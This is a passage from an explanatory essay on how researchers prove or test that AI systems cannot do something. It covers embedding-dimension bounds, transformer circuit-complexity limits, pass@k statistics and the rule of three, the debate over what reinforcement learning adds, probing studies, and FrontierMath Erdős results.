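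An aid may be useless, though, to someone who has not had the right idea. A computer can easily solve the nine-dot problem if a programmer adds a ring of extra points around the dots, making a grid of 25. The program can then try every path of four lines that starts, turns and ends on those points. There are fewer than ten million, and the solution is among them. But to add the ring, the programmer must already have thought of leaving the square. Without it, the program will try only paths that start, turn and end on the nine dots, and the programmer will conclude that the puzzle has no solution.

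## What can prove an inability

The program without the outer points will never solve the nine-dot problem, and we can prove this without running it by checking that every path on its list fails. The proof covers only the paths on that list, so it does not apply to a program with a longer list.

Researchers have proved other inabilities the same way, by reasoning from how a system is built, not by counting its failures. Some of these proofs are very general, but each holds some condition fixed that is easy to forget.

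### Inputs that look the same

Dogs have two kinds of colour sensor in the retina, while most people have three. Wheatley says this is why they cannot see a red ball on green grass.

A light sensor shows why trying harder would not help. Suppose the sensor reports only the total amount of red and green light that reaches it. One card reflects 70 units of red light and 30 of green, and another reflects 30 of red and 70 of green, so the sensor reports 100 for both. A woman sees only the sensor's reading, and her task is to answer "red" for the first card and "green" for the second. Because the reading is the same, any rule she uses gives the same answer for both cards, and she gets one wrong.

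Guessing at random doesn't help either. If she says "red" with probability p whenever she sees 100, she is right about the red card with probability p and about the green card with probability 1 − p. Her average score is one half, whatever p is.

The argument applies to any system whose response depends only on its internal state. If two inputs put it in the same state and no response is right for both, it must get at least one of them wrong. We don't need to know how the system turns that state into a response, or how clever it is.

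But the argument requires that nothing else distinguishes the inputs. Colour-blind drivers can read traffic lights because the red light is at the top. The argument also requires that no response is correct for both inputs, so it would fail if "I can't tell" counted as a correct answer. Finally, it assumes that the sensor setup stays the same. If the woman puts a filter in front of the sensor that lets through only red light, the sensor gives a reading of 70 for one card and 30 for the other, and she can sort them perfectly.

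Even without the filter, she can think about the difference between the cards. She may know that one is red and one is green, and exactly how much light of each colour they reflect. But she can't tell from the reading which card is which.

### Vectors that are too short

A system can also have a different internal state for every input and still be unable to produce every response. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved this for a common kind of search engine.

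These search engines use a text-embedding model, which turns text into a vector, a list of numbers whose fixed length is called the vector's dimension. The search engine makes a vector for every document in advance. It then makes one for each query and returns the documents whose vectors score highest when it multiplies them with the query's.

Suppose each vector had only one number, and three documents had the numbers 1, 2 and 3. A query could favour high numbers and return the second and third documents, or favour low numbers and return the first and second. No query could return the first and third without the second.

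Longer vectors allow more combinations. Weller and colleagues ask how long they must be if some query is to return every possible set of k documents out of n. They require a gap of at least 2γ between the score of the worst document in the set and the score of the best one outside it. All vectors have length 1. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take two different sets of k documents. Some document X is in the first set only, and some document Y is in the second set only.
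2. The query for the first set must score X above Y by at least 2γ, and the query for the second set must score Y above X by at least 2γ.
3. This is possible only if the two query vectors are at least 2γ apart.
4. So we can draw a ball of radius γ around every query vector without any two balls overlapping, and all of them fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ.
5. In d dimensions, a ball's volume is proportional to its radius to the power d. At most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ of the small balls therefore fit inside the large one, and there cannot be more sets than that.

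To return every set of k documents from a collection of n, a search engine needs at least log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ) dimensions, where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. With γ at 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard, it needs at least 12 dimensions to return every pair from a million documents, and at least 3,296 to return every set of a thousand. The largest models that researchers use have about 4,096 dimensions, and most web-scale search engines use fewer than 1,000.

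The required gap matters as much as the number of dimensions. If any gap will do, however small, the number of dimensions depends only on k and not on the number of documents, as acknowledged in an appendix to the paper. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) put the number at 2k + 1 in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, so five dimensions are enough for every pair from any collection. But for a million documents, their formula guarantees a gap of only about 10⁻²⁵, which a computer that stores numbers to seven or eight digits would round away. They also show that a search engine can get close to the largest possible gap with a number of dimensions that grows only with the logarithm of the number of documents. This helps explain why real search engines work so well with about a thousand dimensions.

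*Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) avoids the question of the gap by describing an artificial search task in which the number of dimensions has to grow exponentially with the size of the task, even if tiny differences in score are enough. A search engine that uses several vectors for each text needs far less space for the same task.

### A test that the theorem does not explain

Weller and colleagues also built a test set, called LIMIT, to show the problem in practice. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things an invented person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes apples?" Exactly two documents answer each query. The answers all come from the same 46 documents, and the queries cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs of them.

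On the full set, the embedding models rarely got even 20 per cent of the right documents into their first hundred results. The table shows how some of them did on an easier version with only the 46 documents.

| System | Right documents in first 2 results | Right documents in first 20 results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embed (4,096 dimensions) | 19.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemini Embed (3,072 dimensions) | 33.7% | 87.9% |
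| Promptriever (4,096 dimensions) | 54.3% | 97.7% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (many vectors per text) | 83.5% | 99.1% |
| BM25 (keyword search) | 97.8% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that got all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries in a single prompt, answered every query correctly.

For pairs from 46 documents, the theorem's formula requires only three dimensions. Weller and colleagues found suitable vectors with 12 dimensions by adjusting the numbers directly until they gave the right answers. They acknowledge that embedding models with thousands of dimensions must be failing for reasons other than the theorem as well.

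They used the same method of direct adjustment to estimate how many documents larger vectors could handle. For each number of dimensions, they added documents until the method could no longer fit every pair. They extrapolated from the results for small vectors that 4,096 dimensions would be enough for about 250 million documents. Unlike the theorem, this estimate depends on the method's failures, and suitable vectors may exist even when the method doesn't find them. Bangachev and colleagues found such vectors with far fewer dimensions by using a different formula to measure errors during the adjustment.

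In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026), Wikum, Mishra and colleagues tested more directly whether the vectors were the problem. They kept the models' document vectors and used the known answers to compute a good vector for each query. On nearly all of the 20 datasets, including LIMIT, these query vectors retrieved more than 95 per cent of the right documents. So the document vectors were good enough, but the models failed to turn queries into suitable vectors. After further training on LIMIT, Qwen3 found all the right documents for its training queries, but only 6.8 per cent of them for new queries.

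Wikum and colleagues then prove that some tasks of this kind are hard to learn. In their example, the right documents depend on whether the query contains an odd or an even number of certain keywords, so changing one word can change the whole answer. A small network could do the task perfectly. But a learner that uses only averages over its training examples, as many standard training methods roughly do, would need an exponential number of those averages to do better than chance. A learner with access to individual examples could find the hidden rule quickly by solving a set of equations. The proof therefore applies to one way of learning, and the same network could acquire the ability in another way.

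### Too few steps in a row

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer works on the whole input at once and passes its results to the next. A model with 40 layers therefore has 40 stages to work out its next token, however long the question is.

Suppose someone lays out five cards in the order ABCDE and gives a list of instructions for rearranging them. Swapping the first two cards gives BACDE. Moving the last card to the front then gives EBACD, and swapping the first and third cards gives ABECD. The task is to name the card in front after a thousand such instructions.

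One person would follow the instructions in order, but a team could be much quicker. One member could combine the first two instructions into a single shuffle while another combined the next two, and so on. They could then combine the results in pairs until one shuffle was left. They would need ten rounds for a thousand instructions and twenty for a million. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

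Some tasks have a shortcut. If the task were to add up a thousand numbers and give the remainder after dividing by seven, the order of the numbers would not matter, and a fixed number of rounds would be enough for a list of any length. A more complicated shortcut works for shuffles of up to four cards, but nobody has found one for five.

To find out whether such a shortcut could exist, computer scientists compare transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which computes something like whether all its inputs are 1. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path through it. Three classes of problems matter here, and in all of them the number of gates may grow only as fast as some fixed power of the input's length:

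- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve.
- TC⁰ contains those that circuits of fixed depth can solve if some gates may also compute whether most of their inputs are 1.
- NC¹ contains those that circuits can solve if each gate has at most two inputs and the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, like the number of rounds the team needs.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from earlier proofs that a transformer of fixed depth, answering in one pass, can solve only problems in TC⁰. David Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking shuffles of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. So if any problem in NC¹ lies outside TC⁰, this tracking problem does too, and no transformer of fixed depth can solve it in one pass for every possible number of shuffles.

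Most experts believe that such problems exist, but nobody has proved it. If the experts are wrong, there is a shortcut for five cards, and this proof of inability fails.

The proof also assumes that the numbers inside the transformer get more digits as the input gets longer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes a fixed number of digits, with rounding after every addition. It shows that such a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰. The five-card problem is known to lie outside AC⁰, so here the inability does not depend on a conjecture. These assumptions also seem closer to real models, which usually do their arithmetic with 16 or 32 bits however long the input is.

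We can't predict from either result when a particular model will fail, because both are about lists that grow without limit. If each of the team's rounds took two layers, a transformer with 40 layers could in principle track a million shuffles in one pass. So if a real model fails after 50 shuffles, the theorem does not explain the failure, just as the dimension bound does not explain the scores on LIMIT.

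### Writing the steps down

The limit disappears if the model can write down intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought. It can write BACDE after the first instruction, EBACD after the second, and so on. Each new token becomes input for the next step, so the model can use all its layers again for every instruction and only has to follow one shuffle at a time.

A transformer doesn't need to write much. *Budget-Constrained Embodied Perception* (2026) explains, for a similar task, that five objects have only 120 possible orders, so seven bits are enough to record the current one. So in a single pass, a transformer has enough memory but too few sequential steps.

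Li and colleagues prove more generally that if a circuit with T gates can solve a problem, a transformer can solve it in about T written steps. At each step, the transformer writes the output of one gate, and it looks back at earlier outputs when they are inputs to a later gate. They use this to explain why, in an earlier experiment, a model that wrote a row of dots before its answer did no better than one that answered at once. The dots took up as much space as the steps would have, but they recorded no intermediate results.

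If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the steps add very little, because there are few enough possible texts for a shallow circuit to check all of them at once. Merrill and Sabharwal show that the ability grows with the number of steps. With about as many steps as items in the input, a transformer can do any task that requires keeping track of a fixed number of possible states, such as the 120 orders of the cards. If the number of steps may grow as any fixed power of the input's length, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows the same way. They prove this for a slightly modified transformer.

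Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the five-card problem. Without written steps, the models' accuracy was usually about 20 per cent, no better than choosing one of the five at random. With written steps, they could solve it. The steps might have helped only because they gave the models more to learn from, so Li and colleagues trained other models to predict all the intermediate results without being able to write them down and use them. These models did worse than the ones that could write out their steps.

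Later work has added detail without overturning this picture. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) notes that with written steps, one or two layers are enough to track shuffles of any number of objects. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) gives another task that is impossible in one pass if the same conjecture is true. The input describes two chains of links, and the model has to find the end of the chain containing a given link. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results about transformers without written steps still place them inside TC⁰, while a transformer with unlimited steps can do anything a Turing machine can.

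In practice, a model can also make mistakes in its steps. If it follows each instruction correctly 99 per cent of the time, it has about a 37 per cent chance of following a hundred without a mistake. A way of checking the work may then be more useful than more layers or more steps.

### What is known about brains

Fodor argued that a mind with built-in structure must be closed to some truths, but he did not identify a structure and work out what it excludes. The proofs about sensors, vectors and transformers do, and they can because they cover much less than a whole mind. Each proof concerns a system with certain resources, such as one sensor, a thousand dimensions with a minimum gap, or 40 layers and a single pass, and no longer applies once the system has more.

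Most of these results are also about tasks rather than thoughts a system cannot have. A transformer that can't track a long series of shuffles of five cards in one pass can still represent all 120 orders of the cards, including the right one. But it can't reliably generate the right one without intermediate steps.

The argument from indistinguishable inputs applies to people, at least to their eyes. A television makes yellow by mixing red and green light. The mixture can affect the three kinds of colour sensor in the eye exactly as pure yellow light does. When it does, people can't tell the two apart by looking, though they can with a prism.

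A similar result about thinking is much harder to get. A brain with a finite number of states can tell only a finite number of inputs apart, but that number may be so large that the limit doesn't matter. If a thousand neurons could each be on or off independently, they would have about 10³⁰¹ possible states, far more than anyone could use in a lifetime.

The speed of neurons gives a more useful limit. In the early 1980s, the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that neurons take a few milliseconds to respond, so a person who recognises a face in half a second has time for only about a hundred steps in a row. A transformer that answers in one pass has a similar limit, and people can also get round theirs by taking longer or writing things down.

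Nobody seems to have proved that a human being with time and paper cannot think some particular thought. A proof like those about transformers would require a description of the brain as exact as the description of a transformer, including how precisely neurons represent quantities and how learning changes the connections between them. It would also have to show that the person could not think the thought whatever they wrote down. The proofs about transformers don't help with this, because writing out steps removes the limit they establish.

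## How many failures show that a language model cannot?

Programmers know how a language model is built, but proofs about transformers rarely settle whether a particular model can solve a particular problem. Testers therefore count failures, which is more informative with a language model than with a person. Someone who has failed the nine-dot puzzle is tired and annoyed on her second attempt, and she remembers the first. A language model starts each new conversation from the same state, so an experimenter can ask it the same question ten thousand times and count the successes. The answers differ because the software picks each token at random, using probabilities the model computes.

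### Why "cannot" does not mean zero probability

Under ordinary sampling, every text has some chance of coming out, so if "cannot write" meant "has no chance of writing", there would be no text a model cannot write. The model gives each token a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers. A power of e can be tiny but never zero, so apart from rounding, any token can come next. The random-token model UNIFORM is an extreme case of this.

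Some sampling methods do give certain texts a probability of zero. With top-p set to 0.95, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 95 per cent and discards the rest. A text that needs a discarded token then has no chance of being produced. But a user can make that text possible again by changing the setting, without changing the model, so it would be odd to say that the model is unable to produce it. A useful "cannot" has to mean that success is too rare to matter, and the tester has to specify how rare that is.

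She can compute the probability of one exact text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. But the idea that a box could be a shelf can be worded in countless ways, so to find out how often a model comes up with it, she usually has to collect answers and read them.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the others. All of k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the probability of at least one success is

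pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding in one attempt, it has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 63 per cent chance in 1,000. A tester who stops after ten attempts will almost certainly record a failure.

In practice she doesn't know p. If she gets c correct answers out of n, she could put c/n into the formula, but on average the result would be too low. In 2021 Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used a better estimate to test a model that writes computer programs. They imagined drawing k of the n answers at random and asked how likely the draw was to include a correct one:

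pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If one of ten answers is correct, half of the possible groups of five contain it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50 per cent. Putting p = 0.1 into the first formula gives 41 per cent.

In *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tests AI systems, ran OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro twice on 48 very hard mathematics problems. The model solved six problems in each run and eight in total, so after either run alone, Epoch AI would have counted as failures two problems that the model solved in the other. The two runs used different software around the model, so they were not exact repetitions.

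### What zero successes can show

Often a tester sees no successes at all. She can then work out how large p could still be:

1. If the model succeeds with probability p, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. Find the p for which this would happen only 5 per cent of the time: (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. Take natural logarithms of both sides: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
4. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

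If a model fails every attempt, the upper bound on its success rate is about three divided by the number of attempts, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 failures, the bound is about 1 per cent, because with any higher rate, 300 failures in a row would happen less than one time in 20. To get the bound down to one in a million, the tester needs three million failures. How low it has to be depends on how people will use the model. If they send it a million prompts like those tested each day, a rate just under 1 per cent still means almost 10,000 successes a day.

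The same reasoning applies to test scores that stop rising. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes 32 runs of GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, on a large set of mathematics problems. The share of problems solved at least once seemed to level off below 50 per cent. But the model could still have a success rate of up to 9 per cent on a problem it failed 32 times. When Epoch AI added runs of other models, the share rose to 57 per cent.

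Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, looked for answers in which a problem goes away without a proper cause, for example through divine intervention or unexplained coincidence. Three models (GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) wrote 150 short stories and 150 pieces of practical advice, and none contained such a solution. When Shigemura asked the same models to list solutions of this kind, they did so in 75 of 90 trials. He concludes that the models can produce such solutions but suppress them in ordinary writing.

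The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 per cent on the success rate, and Shigemura's own method gives 1.2 per cent. But both bounds apply to the average over 20 prompts and three models. Each model answered each prompt only five times, and five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 45 per cent. One of the 60 combinations of prompt and model could have had that rate without raising the average above 1 per cent.

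Shigemura also coded all the answers himself and counted doubtful cases as ordinary solutions, which made a count of zero more likely. A second reader with a looser definition of coincidence might have found a few examples among the 150 stories.

The request was also a different task, because listing miracles is not the same as ending a story with one. One version named supernatural intervention and unexplained coincidence as examples, so a model could succeed by repeating the prompt. A closer comparison would have been to ask for a story in which the trouble vanishes for no reason. The models could presumably write one, but the lists are not evidence that they can. It is also unclear whether anything suppressed the miracles. Half of the prompts asked for advice on matters such as a project deadline, where waiting for a miracle would be a bad plan, and human writers usually avoid such endings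 too.

### Does training add abilities or make them reliable?

Counting successes over many attempts has led to a dispute about a method companies use to train models to reason. In this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and the training makes the correct attempts more likely. Models score much higher afterwards, but researchers disagree about whether the models have gained new abilities or only do more reliably what the base model (the model before this training) could already do.

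In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up with and overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one problem set, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

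Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time. It will almost certainly solve both within 128 attempts. Training then raises its rate on one problem to 80 per cent and lowers its rate on the other to 0.01 per cent. The average score on a single attempt rises from 5 to 40 per cent, but the trained model has about a 1 per cent chance of solving the second problem within 128 attempts.

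Training can fail to improve performance on a problem in this way because it uses only sampled attempts. When no attempt at a problem is correct, there is no successful reasoning to reinforce, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains. In some of Yue's experiments, the model made eight attempts at each problem in a batch. If each attempt has a 0.001 chance of success, all eight will fail more than 99 per cent of the time.

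Yue and colleagues conclude that this training adds no fundamentally new reasoning. They also found that the trained model's solutions were among the likelier ones for the base model to write, though they checked this on only two problems. Training a small model to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one did seem to add something, since the small model then beat its base model at every number of attempts.

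One objection is that base models reach many of their correct answers by luck. On the AIME, an American school competition often used to test models, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A model that picked a number at random would have p = 0.001, which gives it a 63 per cent chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,000 attempts. In 2025 Xumeng Wen and colleagues proposed counting an attempt as correct only if the reasoning was also right, and reported that trained models then kept their lead even with many attempts.

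To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions. They found correct reasoning in at least one solution to 24 of 25 school arithmetic problems that a base model solved less than 5 per cent of the time. On the AIME, they found it for five problems out of six, leaving out one unclear case. So luck does not explain most of these successes, though six problems are very few. The base models also overtook the trained ones on programming problems, which is better evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by accident.

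Another reply is that the training was too short. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wider mix of tasks. They reported in 2025 that it could solve some problems it had failed on every attempt before this training. Yue and colleagues had left open whether a model trained for longer would overtake its base model.

Results from 2026 have not ended the dispute. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school arithmetic problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. A problem counted as wrong if the model failed it in a single attempt in which the software always chose the most likely token. When the software sampled tokens at random instead, 23.5 per cent of the base model's attempts were correct, and it solved all 29 problems within 64 attempts, so they were never far beyond its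 ability. In another experiment, 2,000 further steps of training raised accuracy from 30 to 41 per cent, which the paper describes as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) takes Yue's side more bluntly, claiming that this training makes a model more reliable but lets it solve "essentially no problems it couldn't" before. After training, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters did 2.1 percentage points better on single attempts, but the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts fell from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. A year's AIME has 30 problems, and those percentages match 20 and 19 solved, so the fall may be a single problem.

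*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, calls the dispute unresolved. It reports the argument that reinforcement learning cannot extend what a model can do, because it never introduces a token that the base model could not have chosen. But under ordinary sampling, the base model could have chosen any token. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps, and the base model gets each step right half the time. Its chance of completing the proof is about one in 10³⁰, so nobody would see it succeed. If training raises the success rate for each step to 99 per cent, the chance of a complete proof becomes 37 per cent. For any practical purpose, the trained model can then do something new, even though the base model could already do each step.

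Rewarding only complete long proofs would not teach the model to write them, because it would not produce any. But it would complete a five-step proof about 3 per cent of the time, so training could start with short proofs and move on to longer ones as the steps became more reliable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, as its title suggests, also tries to get past the base model's limits by changing how training is organised. In 2025, Lifan Yuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to apply two invented functions one after the other, and found that it could then apply more than two.

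Part of the disagreement is about how many attempts should count. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, but they answer that base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which researchers can feasibly run. These are sensible cutoffs, but any limit found this way depends on both the model and the number of attempts. A trained model that solves fewer problems than its base model at 1,000 attempts might match it at a million.

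### Recognising an answer without producing it

A thousand wrong answers do not show that a model holds no trace of the right one. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book or which company makes a certain vehicle. Each model answered each question 1,000 times. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal numbers for a question and a proposed answer to estimate whether the answer is correct. They trained it on other questions so that it could not memorise the answers.

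Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge by how often a scoring method ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus from Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Google's model Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76 per cent and never produced "Volvo Buses". Gekhman and colleagues show two correct answers and four incorrect ones, which make eight correct-incorrect pairs. The model's probabilities put three of these pairs in the right order, while the probe put all eight in the right order.

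On 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the correct answer to the list. On 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer, although the model had not produced it once. By a stricter count, the figure was 7.2 per cent.

By the rule of three, a model that has failed 1,000 times probably produces the answer less than 0.3 per cent of the time. So in these cases the model almost never generated the answer but encoded enough information to pick it out. The man at the party who cannot recall his neighbour's name is in a similar position if he would recognise it on a list.

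However, recognising an answer may take less knowledge than giving it. A model that encoded only that the B58 is a bus would have some basis for ranking a bus company above other answers. The ranking also comes from the probe, which the model cannot use when it writes. But the probe is so simple that most of the information must come from the model. And when Gekhman and colleagues asked the models directly whether a proposed answer was true, the replies ranked the answers better than the probabilities of generating those answers did, so some of the hidden knowledge can be extracted without a probe.

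The experiment used one wording of each question, and the models might have given some of the missing answers if the wording had been different. None of the models had more than 9 billion parameters.

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) report a related gap in *Structured but Silent*. They trained probes on language models' activations to classify requests to an AI assistant by what the assistant would have to do, such as look something up or make a booking. The probes classified 92 to 95 per cent of the requests correctly, and the same models did much worse when asked to classify them in words. But the probes had learned from 1,600 labelled examples, whereas the models saw only four in the prompt, so part of the gap may come from the models not having learned the labels.

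### Fixation in language models

The formula for pass@k assumes that attempts don't influence each other. This is reasonable if each attempt starts a new conversation. Within one conversation, earlier answers become part of the input for the next answer and can make it more like them.

In 2023, researchers built two tests to see whether language models show the kind of fixation that people do. Yufei Tian and colleagues' test, MacGyver, has about 1,600 everyday problems, many of which require using an object in an unusual way. GPT-4 had plenty of ideas, but it often proposed physically impossible actions. Saeid Naeini and colleagues used puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, in which contestants sort 16 clues into four groups and some clues misleadingly seem to belong together. GPT-4 did much worse than the contestants. Both tests used models that are now several generations old,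 so the results don't show how current models would do.

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, studied a task without a right answer. They asked people and models for ten fitness product ideas, one at a time. The main experiments used GPT-4o, from 2024, and were repeated with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Like people, the models showed fixation. For example, a model that starts with a device for tracking progress may go on to include sensors and tracking in all its later ideas. Ideas from separate conversations with a model were also more similar than ideas from separate people. Deng and colleagues attribute this to people knowing different things, while every conversation draws on the same model.

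Telling a model to answer as an ordinary person, such as a college student who loves Zumba, made its conversations differ more from each other but worsened fixation within each one. Asking it to write short titles first, revise them to be more different, and only then describe the products reduced the fixation. With both instructions, the models' ideas were more varied than people's.

So the choice of prompt affects what a thousand failures can show. Making the sampling more random did not close the gap with people, which suggests that more answers to the same prompt may mostly repeat the same ideas. A tester needs many answers to one prompt to learn how a model does on it, but she should spread her attempts over many different prompts if she wants to know whether the model can come up with an idea at all.

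She also has to decide when two answers contain the same idea. Researchers often use software that scores how similar two texts are, but Deng and colleagues found that wording distorts the scores. The software scored two suggestions to eat more fruit at 0.37, and a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope at 0.71.

### Asking for ideas from after the training texts

If a good answer was in a model's training texts, the model may only be repeating it. One way to rule this out is to train a model only on texts written up to a certain date and see whether it produces a later idea. For example, an experimenter could give a model with a cutoff of 1867 Darwin's evidence about heredity and ask for as many explanations as possible. If one answer in 50 proposed that parent and child grow from the same hereditary material, that would show the idea was not hard to reach from what people had already written.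 We cannot learn this from history, because we cannot repeat Darwin's life to see how often he would have had the idea.

Researchers have started to build such models. In late 2025 a group that included the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth of the University of Zurich announced Ranke-4B, a family of models trained on texts from before various cutoff dates, the earliest being 1913. The group mainly wanted to study how people of the time wrote and thought. No model like this seems to have clearly arrived at a major idea from after its cutoff yet.

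A failure would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1913 than is now on the internet, so models trained only on that text are small and probably worse at reasoning in general. A model that cannot do the physics of 1900 would miss relativity because of that general weakness. The experimenter could check for this by leaving some ideas people had by 1913 out of the training text and seeing whether the model finds them.

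A success would also need checking. A scanned book may have the wrong date or a modern introduction, and a single page of later text could reveal the answer. The person who writes the prompt knows the later idea and may hint at it. For example, asking whether someone in a falling lift would feel his own weight supplies much of the reasoning that led Einstein to general relativity.

### Failure on a budget

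An unsolved mathematical problem has no known solution that could leak into the training texts. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 such problems, all posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose ones that seemed especially difficult and interesting. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. It gets one attempt at each problem and can use up to $300 of computing and work for up to 72 hours.

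GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the software around it. Across all attempts, it solved five:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
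| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126, the two from the official run, every time. Every success on the other three cost more than $300, so under the official rules each would have run out of money and counted as a failure. The pass@k formula takes the chance of success in one attempt as given, but here that chance seems to depend heavily on how long the attempt can run. A tester who only repeats cheap attempts may therefore never see what a more expensive one would find. The five solutions took more than $220,000 of computing across all attempts, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

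Epoch AI reports 172 failed attempts at the other 63 problems, but these are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The 63 problems are those left after removing every one that Astra solved, so the number of successes had to be zero. Without that selection, the rule of three would put the success rate below about 1.7 per cent. Most of the problems had only two to five attempts, and three failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 63 per cent.

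A model may also find a proof but be unable to write it in Lean. When an OpenAI model solved another of Erdős's problems in 2026, its proof was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, warn that for this reason the scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability. They also cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures, so nobody can work out a success rate.

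Anyone who claims that a new model can do what earlier ones could not needs a record of the earlier models' failures too. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* makes this objection to a celebrated AI solution of an Erdős problem. A mathematician later got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale, to reproduce the result. In another case, two people got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve an open problem from a different Epoch AI collection. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and the ordinary GPT-5.4 could then solve it at least some of the time. Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to write a good prompt, but some of these models might have solved the problem earlier if someone had asked them often enough.

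Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists the problems that anyone has solved, with or without AI. By 29 October, the list included 17 of the 68 problems. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs that month, so several problems that Astra had failed on every attempt were solved only about two months later.

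## How to test whether an AI system lacks a capacity

Failures on a flawed test don't show that a system lacks a capacity. In June 2025, researchers at Apple gave well-known puzzles to language models trained to reason step by step. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that the models solved small puzzles, did worse on larger ones, and failed almost every time beyond a certain size. Some people took this as proof that such models cannot reason, but others replied that the test could not have shown this.

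### Four puzzles and a collapse

The best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks, the largest at the bottom, stands on one of three pegs. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. She has to move all the other disks out of the way before she can move the largest, and then move them all again to put them back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves needed and adds one.

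| Puzzle | Goal | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 (255 for eight disks) |
| Checkers Jumping | Make n red and n blue checkers change places on a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 (24 for four of each colour) |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with another agent unless her own is there | 11 for three pairs |
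| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | Depends on the arrangement |

The models had to write out every move within 64,000 tokens, without running any programs. A simulator checked the moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks almost every time but began to fail at about eight. It also failed River Crossing with only three pairs.

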